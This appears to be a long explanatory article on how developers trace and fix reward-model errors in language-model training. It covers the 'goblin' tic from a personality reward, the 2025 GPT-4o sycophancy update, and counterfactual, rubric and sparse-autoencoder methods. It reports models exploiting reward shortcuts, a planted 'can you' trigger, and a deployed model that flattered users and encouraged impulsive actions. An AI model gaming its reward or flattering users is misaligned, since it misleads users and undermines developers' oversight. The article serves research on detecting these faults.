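The investigators used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help search the outputs from reinforcement learning. They compared responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither word, and checked how each reward had scored the two groups. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately because it scored responses containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

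Keeping the task the same matters because goblins come up more often in some tasks than in others. If fantasy stories usually score higher than tax advice, goblins will appear alongside high scores even if mentioning them has no effect on the reward. Comparing responses to the same task also resembles GRPO's comparison within a group, although OpenAI does not say which algorithm it used.

OpenAI does not publish the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores. A share of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, with outputs containing the creature words scoring higher in 16 of them. If the words made no difference and each dataset were equally likely to go either way, a result of 16 or more out of 21 would occur about 1.3% of the time. That would be fairly strong evidence if the investigators had examined only one reward, but they picked this one out from several. If they had examined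 20, the chance that at least one would do this well by luck would be nearly one in four. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, because the reward that stood out was the one for the personality that produced most of the goblin mentions.

It is harder to tell which feature of the responses raised the reward. The responses answered the same task but differed in more than one word, and a response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. Suppose every playful response scores 0.80 and every plain one scores 0.60, whether or not it mentions a creature. If 90% of the responses with goblins are playful and 40% of the others are, the two groups average 0.78 and 0.68. The responses with goblins would score 0.10 higher on average, entirely because more of them are playful.

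Comparing responses that mention goblins only with equally playful responses that don't would reduce this problem. A counterfactual pair, identical except that "bug" replaces "goblin", would isolate the word's effect. OpenAI does not report either test.

The policy could have learned the habit whether the reward favored creatures specifically or any playful flourish, but the difference matters more for the repair. In the first case, replacing creatures with other metaphors would remove the reward advantage. In the second, a policy that could no longer mention goblins might learn another catchphrase.

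### How the goblins left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without the prompt. To find out why, the investigators tracked how often it mentioned them with and without the prompt as training progressed. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concludes that the habit probably spread from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behavior.

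This is likely, but parallel increases could have a common cause, such as another part of training that encouraged mentions of creatures everywhere. Training two copies of the model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, would distinguish between these explanations. The increases also look less uniform in ChatGPT than in training. According to PC Gamer, goblin mentions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rose by 737% under the Quirky personality, 265% under Friendly and only 64% under Default, and they fell under Efficient and Professional. These figures don't contradict the training curves, because they compare released models in everyday use, but they suggest that the habit spread mostly to other informal personalities.

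OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward made creature words more common in the policy's responses, and some of these were later used for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate sample answers. A model trained on those responses would use the words more readily, even without the reward. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

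An experiment inspired by the incident suggests that this second route may have been important. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned small models on answers containing "goblin", using a different system prompt for each model. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, trained with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", mentioned goblins in 56% of its answers under that prompt and 39% under other prompts. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, where the rate was 62 percentage points higher than under other prompts.

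This changed if a model had first learned to mention goblins with no system prompt. Later goblin training under a specific prompt then affected its answers whatever the prompt, and the average gap for three such prompts fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. So a reward confined to the Nerdy prompt might have mostly affected answers under that prompt in a fresh model, but had much wider effects in a model whose general training data already contained goblins. However, Zhao and colleagues taught the habit by example, while OpenAI's model learned it from a reward, and ChatGPT's models are presumably far larger.

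### Four months and another model

About four months passed between the first word count and the retirement of the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. By the time the investigators found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training. It launched without the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

The simplest fix was to retire the personality. If its users had switched to other personalities and seen goblins at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds. OpenAI reports a drop for GPT-5.4 but gives no figure for it in the text. The company also removed the reward from training and filtered out training data that contained creature words. Such a filter can also remove legitimate uses. The search of GPT-5.5's data found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were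 legitimate.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. When staff tested it in Codex, they immediately noticed that it mentioned the creatures, so OpenAI added a prompt instruction not to mention goblins, pigeons or other animals unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt, and that the public could read it on the code-sharing site GitHub before OpenAI explained the cause. The instruction did not change the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command for starting Codex without it, for users who wanted the model to mention goblins again.

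Zhao and colleagues tested a way to stop such a habit from spreading. While training a model to mention goblins under one prompt, they penalized any change in its answers when there was no system prompt. Mentions under other prompts fell from 39% to under 5%, while mentions under the training prompt stayed at about 60%. The method doesn't require knowing about the goblins in advance. It would not have reduced goblin mentions under the Nerdy personality, but it might have kept the habit from spreading beyond it.

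OpenAI might also have diagnosed the error earlier with the method that eventually worked, comparing responses to the same task. It first counted the words in November but reports no breakdown by personality or reward from that time. If the Nerdy reward already favored responses that mentioned creatures, the comparison could have revealed this before GPT-5.5 was trained on the affected data.

### What written reasons might have shown

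OpenAI calls the Nerdy reward only a "reward signal" and does not say whether it came from a scalar model or from a judge that wrote reasons for its scores. The company has worked with both kinds. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, describes scalar models trained on human preferences and judges that follow written rubrics. A judge could easily have used the description of the Nerdy personality as its criterion, but there is no public evidence that one did.

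We can therefore only infer what rationales would have shown. Suppose a judge did score these responses, and a user asked why a program was running out of memory. The policy's response attributes the problem to "a little goblin that hoards every scrap it finds" and then explains the bug correctly. The judge might write, "The goblin metaphor is playful and makes a dry subject memorable. This fits the personality very well." It might then give the response 9 out of 10.

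Nothing in this invented rationale is wrong. The response contains the metaphor, the prompt asked for playful language, and the metaphor may have raised the score. The score is also defensible, since OpenAI says that one "little goblin" could be charming. The problem is the policy's repetition of the metaphor across conversations, which a judge that reads one response at a time cannot detect. Testing the rationale for faithfulness would not help either, because the rationale might well pass.

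As with "feel free to ask", developers would find the pattern only by counting across many records. They could count mentions of the creatures in the rationales, but counting them in the responses would show the same rise, and the responses exist whatever kind of reward the developers use.

Rationales would help most before anyone suspected a problem with goblins. Developers could have a language model sort the judge's reasons for high scores into groups and see which groups were growing. A group called "creature metaphors" would include the raccoons and pigeons, which OpenAI found only after it had identified the goblins. Developers could also use this group to identify the reward responsible without comparing all the rewards.

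This depends on the judge naming the creatures in its rationales. If it wrote only "playful and vivid language", sorting the rationales would show increasing playfulness, which the Nerdy reward was supposed to produce. Developers would again have to count words in the responses.

### The GPT-4o update of spring 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI had dealt with a more serious reward error much faster, but only after release. On April 25, 2025, it finished rolling out a GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, two days later. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

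OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) identifies a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a likely major cause of the sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this reward and other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't describe a comparison of responses by reward like the one in the goblin investigation.

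The new reward could have made flattery score higher overall without any single reward malfunctioning. Suppose, as an invented example, that a flattering answer scores 0.10 lower than a frank one on the primary reward and 0.15 higher on user feedback. If the primary reward has a weight of 80% and user feedback 20%, flattery lowers the total by 0.05. At equal weights, it raises the total by 0.025. Flattery raises the total whenever user feedback has a weight of more than 40%. Developers therefore need to store each reward separately and also check the weighted total. OpenAI says that each change in the update had looked beneficial individually.

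Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behavior generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but had not included a test for it in the launch checks or told the testers to look for it. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had gone into the reward.

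The method from the goblin investigation could have been useful here, but it would have taken more work because a person or a model has to judge whether an answer is sycophantic, while a program can search for the word "goblin". After labeling a sample, the investigators could have checked whether each reward, and the weighted total, scored sycophantic answers higher than other answers to the same prompt. They would have had no rationale to read for the thumbs-up reward, because a thumbs-up doesn't include a reason.

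Sodhi and colleagues later developed a way to get a written description of what a reward model favors when the model produces only scores. They trained a language model to write rubrics, and rewarded it when a judge using its rubric preferred the same responses as the reward model. One reward model was trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users. A rubric for it described an apparent preference for answers that accept the user's premise and confirm their perspective. The rubric for a model trained on experts' preferences included a warning against excessive validation. Sodhi and colleagues point out that optimizing for the first set of preferences could produce the kind of sycophancy seen in GPT-4o.

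The rubrics for the ordinary users' model agreed with it on about 76% of new pairs, so they leave many of its choices unexplained. They are also better suited to finding a broad preference, such as for agreement with the user, than a narrow one, such as for goblins. A line about goblins would change the judge's choice in very few pairs, so the model writing the rubrics would be unlikely to include it.

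## Explaining scalar reward models with altered responses and internal features

If developers already suspect that a scalar reward model favors a particular word, such as "goblin", they can test this using only the model's scores on counterfactual pairs.

### One word in a thousand pairs

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, ran this test on a reward model whose flaw they had caused themselves. They first trained a policy to answer prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that kept mentioning "AI" or a poor one that didn't, with roughly equal probability. GPT-4.1 ranked the policy's answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers trained a scalar reward model on the best and worst answer to each prompt. Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41% of these pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%.

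For the test, GPT-4.1-mini wrote two answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, similar in content except that only one contained the word "AI". The reward model gave the answers with "AI" an average score of 5.84 and the others 5.23, and it scored the "AI" version higher in 76.9% of pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.61 implies a 65% chance that people would prefer the "AI" version. GPT-4.1-mini wrote both versions, so its writing style is unlikely to explain the gap.

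GPT-4.1, which had supplied the rankings, chose the version without "AI" 79.4% of the time when it compared pairs that differed mainly in that word. The reward model had learned to score the word highly only because it accompanied good answers in the training data.

Training the policy with this reward raised the share of its answers that mention AI from 19% to 100%. A reward model without the flaw might not have prevented the increase. Four public reward models passed the same test, scoring answers higher without the word. The share still rose when the researchers used each of these models to pick the best of up to 16 answers from the policy, because the models rewarded quality and this policy's good answers were the ones that mentioned AI.

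The test therefore shows whether a reward model responds to a feature, but not whether training will spread it. To predict that, developers also need to compare the scores of the policy's own responses that contain the feature with the scores of those that don't, as in the goblin investigation. If only this comparison shows a gap, replacing the reward model probably won't help, and developers should look for what links the feature to quality in the policy's responses.

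The skewed preference data caused some harm by itself. Hahm and colleagues took two other policies, in which the word had no link to quality, trained a new reward model for each on the same data, and then trained the policies with these reward models. Between the start of training and the checkpoint with the best-rated answers, mentions of AI rose from 10% to 21% in one policy and from 11% to 15% in the other.

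### Known biases and a linear correction

The same approach can measure known biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five scalar models: three from the Skywork family, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

| Bias | Test | Result | Effect of a linear correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Lengthen correct math answers from about 170 to 480 words and compare them with wrong answers | The old model favors long answers; several newer ones penalize them | Gap shrinks |
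| Uncertainty | Begin a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" | Accuracy falls by 22.6% on average | Penalty shrinks in all five |
| Position | Move the correct answer within a list of options | Results vary by 2% to 28% with position | Variation shrinks in three |
| Sycophancy | Have the user suggest a wrong answer | Models side with the user 24% to 63% of the time | No improvement without a cost elsewhere |
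| Model style | Correlate the reward with how typical a response is of a particular language model | Average correlation of about 0.1, but 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models | Classed as resistant |

The length results show why a bias needs measuring even after an attempt to fix it. The newer models' developers chose training data to remove the preference for long answers, but several of these models now sometimes score a short wrong answer higher than a long correct one.

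The correction works on the reward model's activations, the list of numbers that the last layer converts into a score. To find a direction for length, the researchers average the activations for long correct answers, subtract the average for short ones, and scale the result to length 1. Calling this direction $p$ and a response's activations $h$, they replace $h$ with

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

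The product $p \cdot h$ measures how far the response lies along the length direction, and $\alpha$ sets how much of that to remove. Removing it doesn't require retraining the reward model. If the last layer is a weighted sum with weights $w$, the score falls by $\alpha\,(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$. Suppose a response lies 3 units along the direction and each unit adds 0.2 to the score. With $\alpha = 1$, its score falls by 0.6, while a response at zero keeps its score.

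On a varied set of prompts, the correction reduced the correlation between the old model's rewards and response length from 0.61 to 0.07. The five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, dropped slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the models picked the best of 64 answers to math problems, the correction raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Removing a whole direction can also discard useful information. Fein and colleagues attached low, medium or high confidence to answers and measured how each reward model's preference for high confidence correlated with its ability to identify the correct answer. Removing the whole direction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Removal at half strength left the second model's correlation at 0.35. Developers therefore need answers of known correctness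 to set the strength $\alpha$.

Sycophancy was hard to correct for a similar reason. Agreeing with the user is a mistake only when the user is wrong, but the activations mix both cases, so the correction couldn't reduce harmful agreement without also reducing helpful agreement or causing other problems. The researchers used only questions that the reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion.

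### Reasons that pass a test

All of these tests start with a feature that someone has chosen. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, corrects five style biases, including length and number of paragraphs. These were chosen because earlier work or the paper's own experiments had shown that models exploit them.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) uses a language model to propose the features instead. The model receives a prompt, two responses, and the reward model's preference between them. It proposes reasons for the preference, each describing one behavior that a small edit could add or remove. A second model checks that the behavior is present in the higher-scoring response and weaker or absent in the other, and marks the relevant phrases. It then adds the behavior to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring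 one, changing as little else as possible. The reward model scores both edited responses, and a reason passes only if adding the behavior raised the reward and removing it lowered the reward.

Testing a reason by both adding and removing the behavior guards against mistaking the effect of the editing model's style for the effect of the behavior. If the reward model gives higher rewards to that style, both edits will tend to raise the reward, and the reason will fail the removal test.

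In one example, a user asks for the solution of 2*v* − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. One response works through steps to reach 24, and the other just states that the answer is 4. The reward model scored them 4.8 and 2.4. The explainer's hypothesis was that the reward model favors step-by-step explanations. Adding steps to the second response raised its reward by 1.3, and removing them from the first lowered its reward by 3.6, so the reward model was giving the first response credit for showing steps even though the steps were wrong.

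A reason can pass an editing test and still be misleading. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", the proposed reason was that the better response answers the question before giving context. The editing model added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a muddled response that partly credited cattle with wings, and the reward rose from 0.3 to 3.0. Because the edit both put an answer first and made the response more accurate, either change could have raised the reward.

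To build the explainer, the researchers first trained a small language model to imitate reasons written by GPT-4o. They then tested its proposals on 4,000 pairs and trained it to favor the kind that passed. On 300 new pairs, this second stage raised the share of reasons that passed in both directions from 25–40% to 38–48%, depending on the reward model and the explainer, but most still failed. Any change in the expected direction counted, however small, so chance alone would produce a 25% pass rate if the two directions were independent.

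### Tested reasons and a judge's own reasons

The GPT-4o results show how convincing an untested explanation can be. He et al. gave another model one of GPT-4o's reasons and the two responses, and asked which response fit the reason better. That model picked the higher-reward response 75% to 79% of the time, but only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's reasons passed the editing test in both directions. The reasons usually described a real difference between the responses, but the edits often couldn't confirm that the difference was a cause of the score.

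A judge's stored rationale can have the same weakness, which the edits to the Moon answers were designed to reveal. But GPT-4o's pass rate doesn't carry over to judges, because GPT-4o was guessing why another model had given a score. A judge that reasons before its verdict writes text that can influence the verdict, so its reasons may be right more often. They may also be harder to doubt, because they appear to come from the model that made the decision.

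### Six shortcuts from fifty pairs

He and colleagues looked for reward errors in 50 response pairs scored by the scalar reward model RM-Mistral-7B. They kept a reason only if it passed in both directions and the reward model had disagreed with people about which response was better. GPT-5.5 then grouped and filtered these reasons, leaving six mechanisms. The researchers illustrate each with a change to the sentence "You can expect around 70% accuracy", an answer to a question about a model's performance.

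| Mechanism | Change to the sentence |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Repeats the estimate in other words |
| Polished prestige style | Replaces "expect" with "anticipate" and "around" with "approximately" |
| Contextual mirroring | First restates the earlier accuracy that the user gave |
| Scope broadening | Mentions precision and recall, which the user didn't ask about |
| Assertive decisiveness | Replaces "can expect" with "should expect" |
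| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" |

Developers might have thought of padding on their own, but probably not of contextual mirroring. They could also easily overlook the last mechanism, because stating one's uncertainty is normally good.

Identifying these as errors depended largely on human preferences, which a training log doesn't normally contain. When He and colleagues summarized the explainer's reasons for 100 pairs without filtering by human preferences, they got 15 tendencies. Many are desirable, such as correcting a false premise or giving concrete examples. The list also includes two that conflict, answering without digression and expanding beyond the question. It shows what can raise a score, but not which tendency will have more effect on the score of a given response.

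The 50 pairs are also a small sample. Reward models usually agree with people on most pairs, so the six mechanisms probably come from a minority of the 50.

### Using the shortcuts to repair the reward model

He and colleagues then looked for mechanisms in two more reward models and used the findings to retrain all three. They took pairs with known preferences and had GPT-4o add a mechanism to the worse response without improving its substance. They used a second call to GPT-4o to check that the other response was still better. They mixed the resulting 528 to 811 pairs per reward model with an equal number of ordinary pairs. As a control, they trained each reward model on the same total number of pairs, all of them ordinary.

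Each cell gives the score before training, after training on ordinary pairs only, and after training on the mixture.

| Reward model | RewardHackBench (exploits) | JudgeBiasBench (biases) | JudgeBench (general ability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, Llama 3 | 70.2, 74.8, 77.8 | 62.6, 65.1, 70.4 | 58.6, 59.4, 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2, 76.2, 78.7 | 69.0, 70.1, 74.5 | 63.5, 61.6, 62.2 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 1.7B | 76.9, 77.6, 78.0 | 75.8, 76.4, 76.6 | 70.7, 71.5, 70.3 |

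Training on the mixture raised RM-Mistral-7B's RewardHackBench score by 8.5 points, but training on ordinary pairs alone, the control, raised it by 6.0. The mechanisms contributed more on JudgeBiasBench, where the mixture beat ordinary pairs by 4.4 points. For the Skywork model, initially the strongest, the mixture added less than half a point on either test. These benchmarks show that the reward models became harder to fool with prepared responses, but testing whether a policy would find other shortcuts would require training one.

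### Naming the features inside a reward model

Another approach is to look for features in the reward model's activations instead of the responses. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognizable, such as computer code or an insult. To name a feature, researchers collect texts that activate it and ask a language model what the texts have in common.

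Zhang and colleagues, who proposed splitting a score into weighted features, put a sparse autoencoder halfway through a Llama model and removed the layers after it. Their reward model, SARM, computes its score directly from the features:

$$r = \sum_i z_i\, w_i$$

Here $z_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active and $w_i$ is its learned weight. The version built from an 8-billion-parameter model has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. The score is exactly the sum of the active features' contributions. A feature that GPT-4o described as calculations and programming has a weight of +0.00080, and one it described as harmful actions and advice has a weight of −0.00088.

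This design didn't reduce SARM's accuracy. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 71.8 for a conventional Skywork reward model. When the researchers replaced the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size and then trained that layer, the score fell to 68.4.

The names of the features are less certain than the arithmetic that combines them into a score. GPT-4o described one positively weighted feature as ethical considerations. The texts that activate it include advice against asking for passwords and similar information by email, but also a polite closing that ends in "feel free to ask", a phrase rewarded by a hidden bonus in one of the CHERRL runs. Someone who trusted the label would think the reward model was rewarding ethics, but a policy might get some of the same reward with a closing line. SARM reads the features at the end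 of a response, which could make this easier.

Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safety by a constant to test whether this would change the reward. Rewards for good responses to safety prompts rose, while other rewards hardly changed. Changing a weight must change the reward of every response that activates the feature, so the informative result is that this feature was active mainly on the intended responses.

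Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used a sparse autoencoder to examine an existing reward model's training data. They looked for features that were much more active in preferred responses than in rejected ones, or the reverse. For each feature, they calculated

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the feature's total activity in preferred and rejected responses, and $C$ keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. Of 16,384 features, they kept 32 that GPT-4o rated as highly relevant to safety.

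The top feature had a score of 0.59, so it was at least 3.9 times as active in preferred responses as in rejected ones. GPT-4o labeled it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, which is odd for a feature associated with the safer responses. The feature may be active when a response discusses harm in order to reject it. If so, a developer who used the label to decide which behavior to penalize would penalize the wrong one.

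Shi and colleagues used the features to select training pairs but didn't edit the features. With a 1-billion-parameter reward model, reversing the labels of the 5% of pairs that most strongly favored safety lowered its safety score from 92.3 to 71.8, while its score for ordinary conversation rose slightly. Reversing a random 5% gave a safety score of 92.8. This is good evidence that the 32 features together track safety. Removing the 4% of pairs that favored safety least raised the safety score to 94.2, compared with 93.0 for random removal, so selecting pairs with the features was more effective for lowering the safety score than for raising it.

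### Limits of internal features

Finding a plausible feature doesn't show that the score depends on it. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) ranks features by how much their average activity differs between two classes of reasoning examples. The differences were modest and spread over many features. One interpretable feature was active on mathematical symbols, and another on words such as "think" and "must" and on common function words. The paper explicitly doesn't claim that either feature causes the reasoning.

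*DECODE* (2026) also notes that a sparse autoencoder can divide one concept arbitrarily. Two features might each respond to some mathematical terms, with no meaningful difference between the two groups. Automatically written descriptions of features can be unfaithful, and people can't check tens of thousands of them. Failing to find a feature for a concept is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, since the cause may be the choice of layer or the size of the autoencoder, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

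*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well features match seven attributes chosen in advance, including length, confidence and emoji use. With an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the best-matching features had an average correlation of only 0.26 with the attributes. Training the autoencoder on measured attributes and edited responses raised the average correlation to 0.55.

Even these better features didn't directly show how to repair the reward. Each feature has a direction that the autoencoder uses to rebuild the activations. Reducing the reward model's reliance on that direction improved accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points on three bias benchmarks. When the researchers instead used the direction in which activations actually varied with the attribute, accuracy rose by 6.0 to 15.7 points.

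Combining several such edits helped further. On pairs where style and human preference conflict, average accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, so the reward models went from usually scoring the wrong response higher to performing at about chance.

Liu and colleagues also trained policies with the edited rewards. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy wrote 274 words per response before training, 331 after training with the original RM-Mistral-7B, and 285 after training with the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the responses of the policy trained with the edited reward higher for quality (4.53 out of 10, compared with 4.29) and lower for sycophancy. For a Llama policy, quality was the same under both rewards, and the edited one again led to less padding and sycophancy. So removing a measured bias from a scalar reward model can improve the policy's behavior, at least if someone has named the bias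 beforehand.

### Scores and rationales on the same tasks

One argument for scalar models is that they produce no persuasive text that could mislead developers. Developers who read that a response is "more accurate" may stop looking for an explanation, whereas they know that rewards of 5.84 and 5.23 still need one. The counterargument is that someone must first think of the feature to test. Few people would compare answers with and without "AI" unless they already suspected that the word affected the reward.

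RewardExplainer weakens that reply by producing text, but an explainer's reasons and GPT-4o's names for features are as easy to believe as a judge's rationale. The advantage comes from editing responses, and developers can test judges with the same edits.

Stored rationales are probably better at suggesting an unforeseen error, provided the judge mentions the feature. Every rollout already has one, and developers can search or sort them without human preferences. When the judge doesn't mention the feature, methods based on scores are more likely to reveal the error. Hahm and colleagues, for example, checked whether high- and low-reward responses to the same prompt formed separate clusters in a language model's activations. The most common two-word phrase in the prompts this method flagged was "can you", the trigger they had planted. But the method had a false positive rate of 56%, so developers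 using it would investigate many errors that don't exist.

Scalar models are easier to use for confirming a suspected error. They normally give the same response the same score every time, so one new score per edit is enough, whereas a judge that samples its reasoning may need dozens of comparisons. The change in a scalar score also shows how large an edit's effect is. A judge's verdict can stay at 4 out of 4 while its preference weakens, and this is visible only if the log includes the probabilities behind the verdict.

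SARM breaks a single score into exact contributions from internal features, but the labels on those features may be wrong. A rationale is easier to read, though it may not reflect how the model reached the score. Rationales are much more useful for finding a misread criterion. When Gemini gave a student 11 points out of 14, its explanation included the rule it had used to award points after an error. A list of active features would probably not reveal that rule, and a scalar model trained only on preferences has no written criterion to check the rule against.

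With a scalar model, developers can generate explanations only when they want them. Once the explainer is trained, examining 50 pairs the way He and colleagues did, with three proposed reasons per pair, takes at most about 500 calls to language models and 300 new scores. Training the smaller versions of the explainer took about three and a half hours on one graphics processor, in addition to the edits on 4,000 pairs. A judge that writes rationales throughout a long run may produce more than a million of them. If developers need the judge for its verdicts anyway, keeping the text adds only storage and reading time. If a scalar model would have trained the policy equally well, they are generating a million rationales when they will read only a few hundred.
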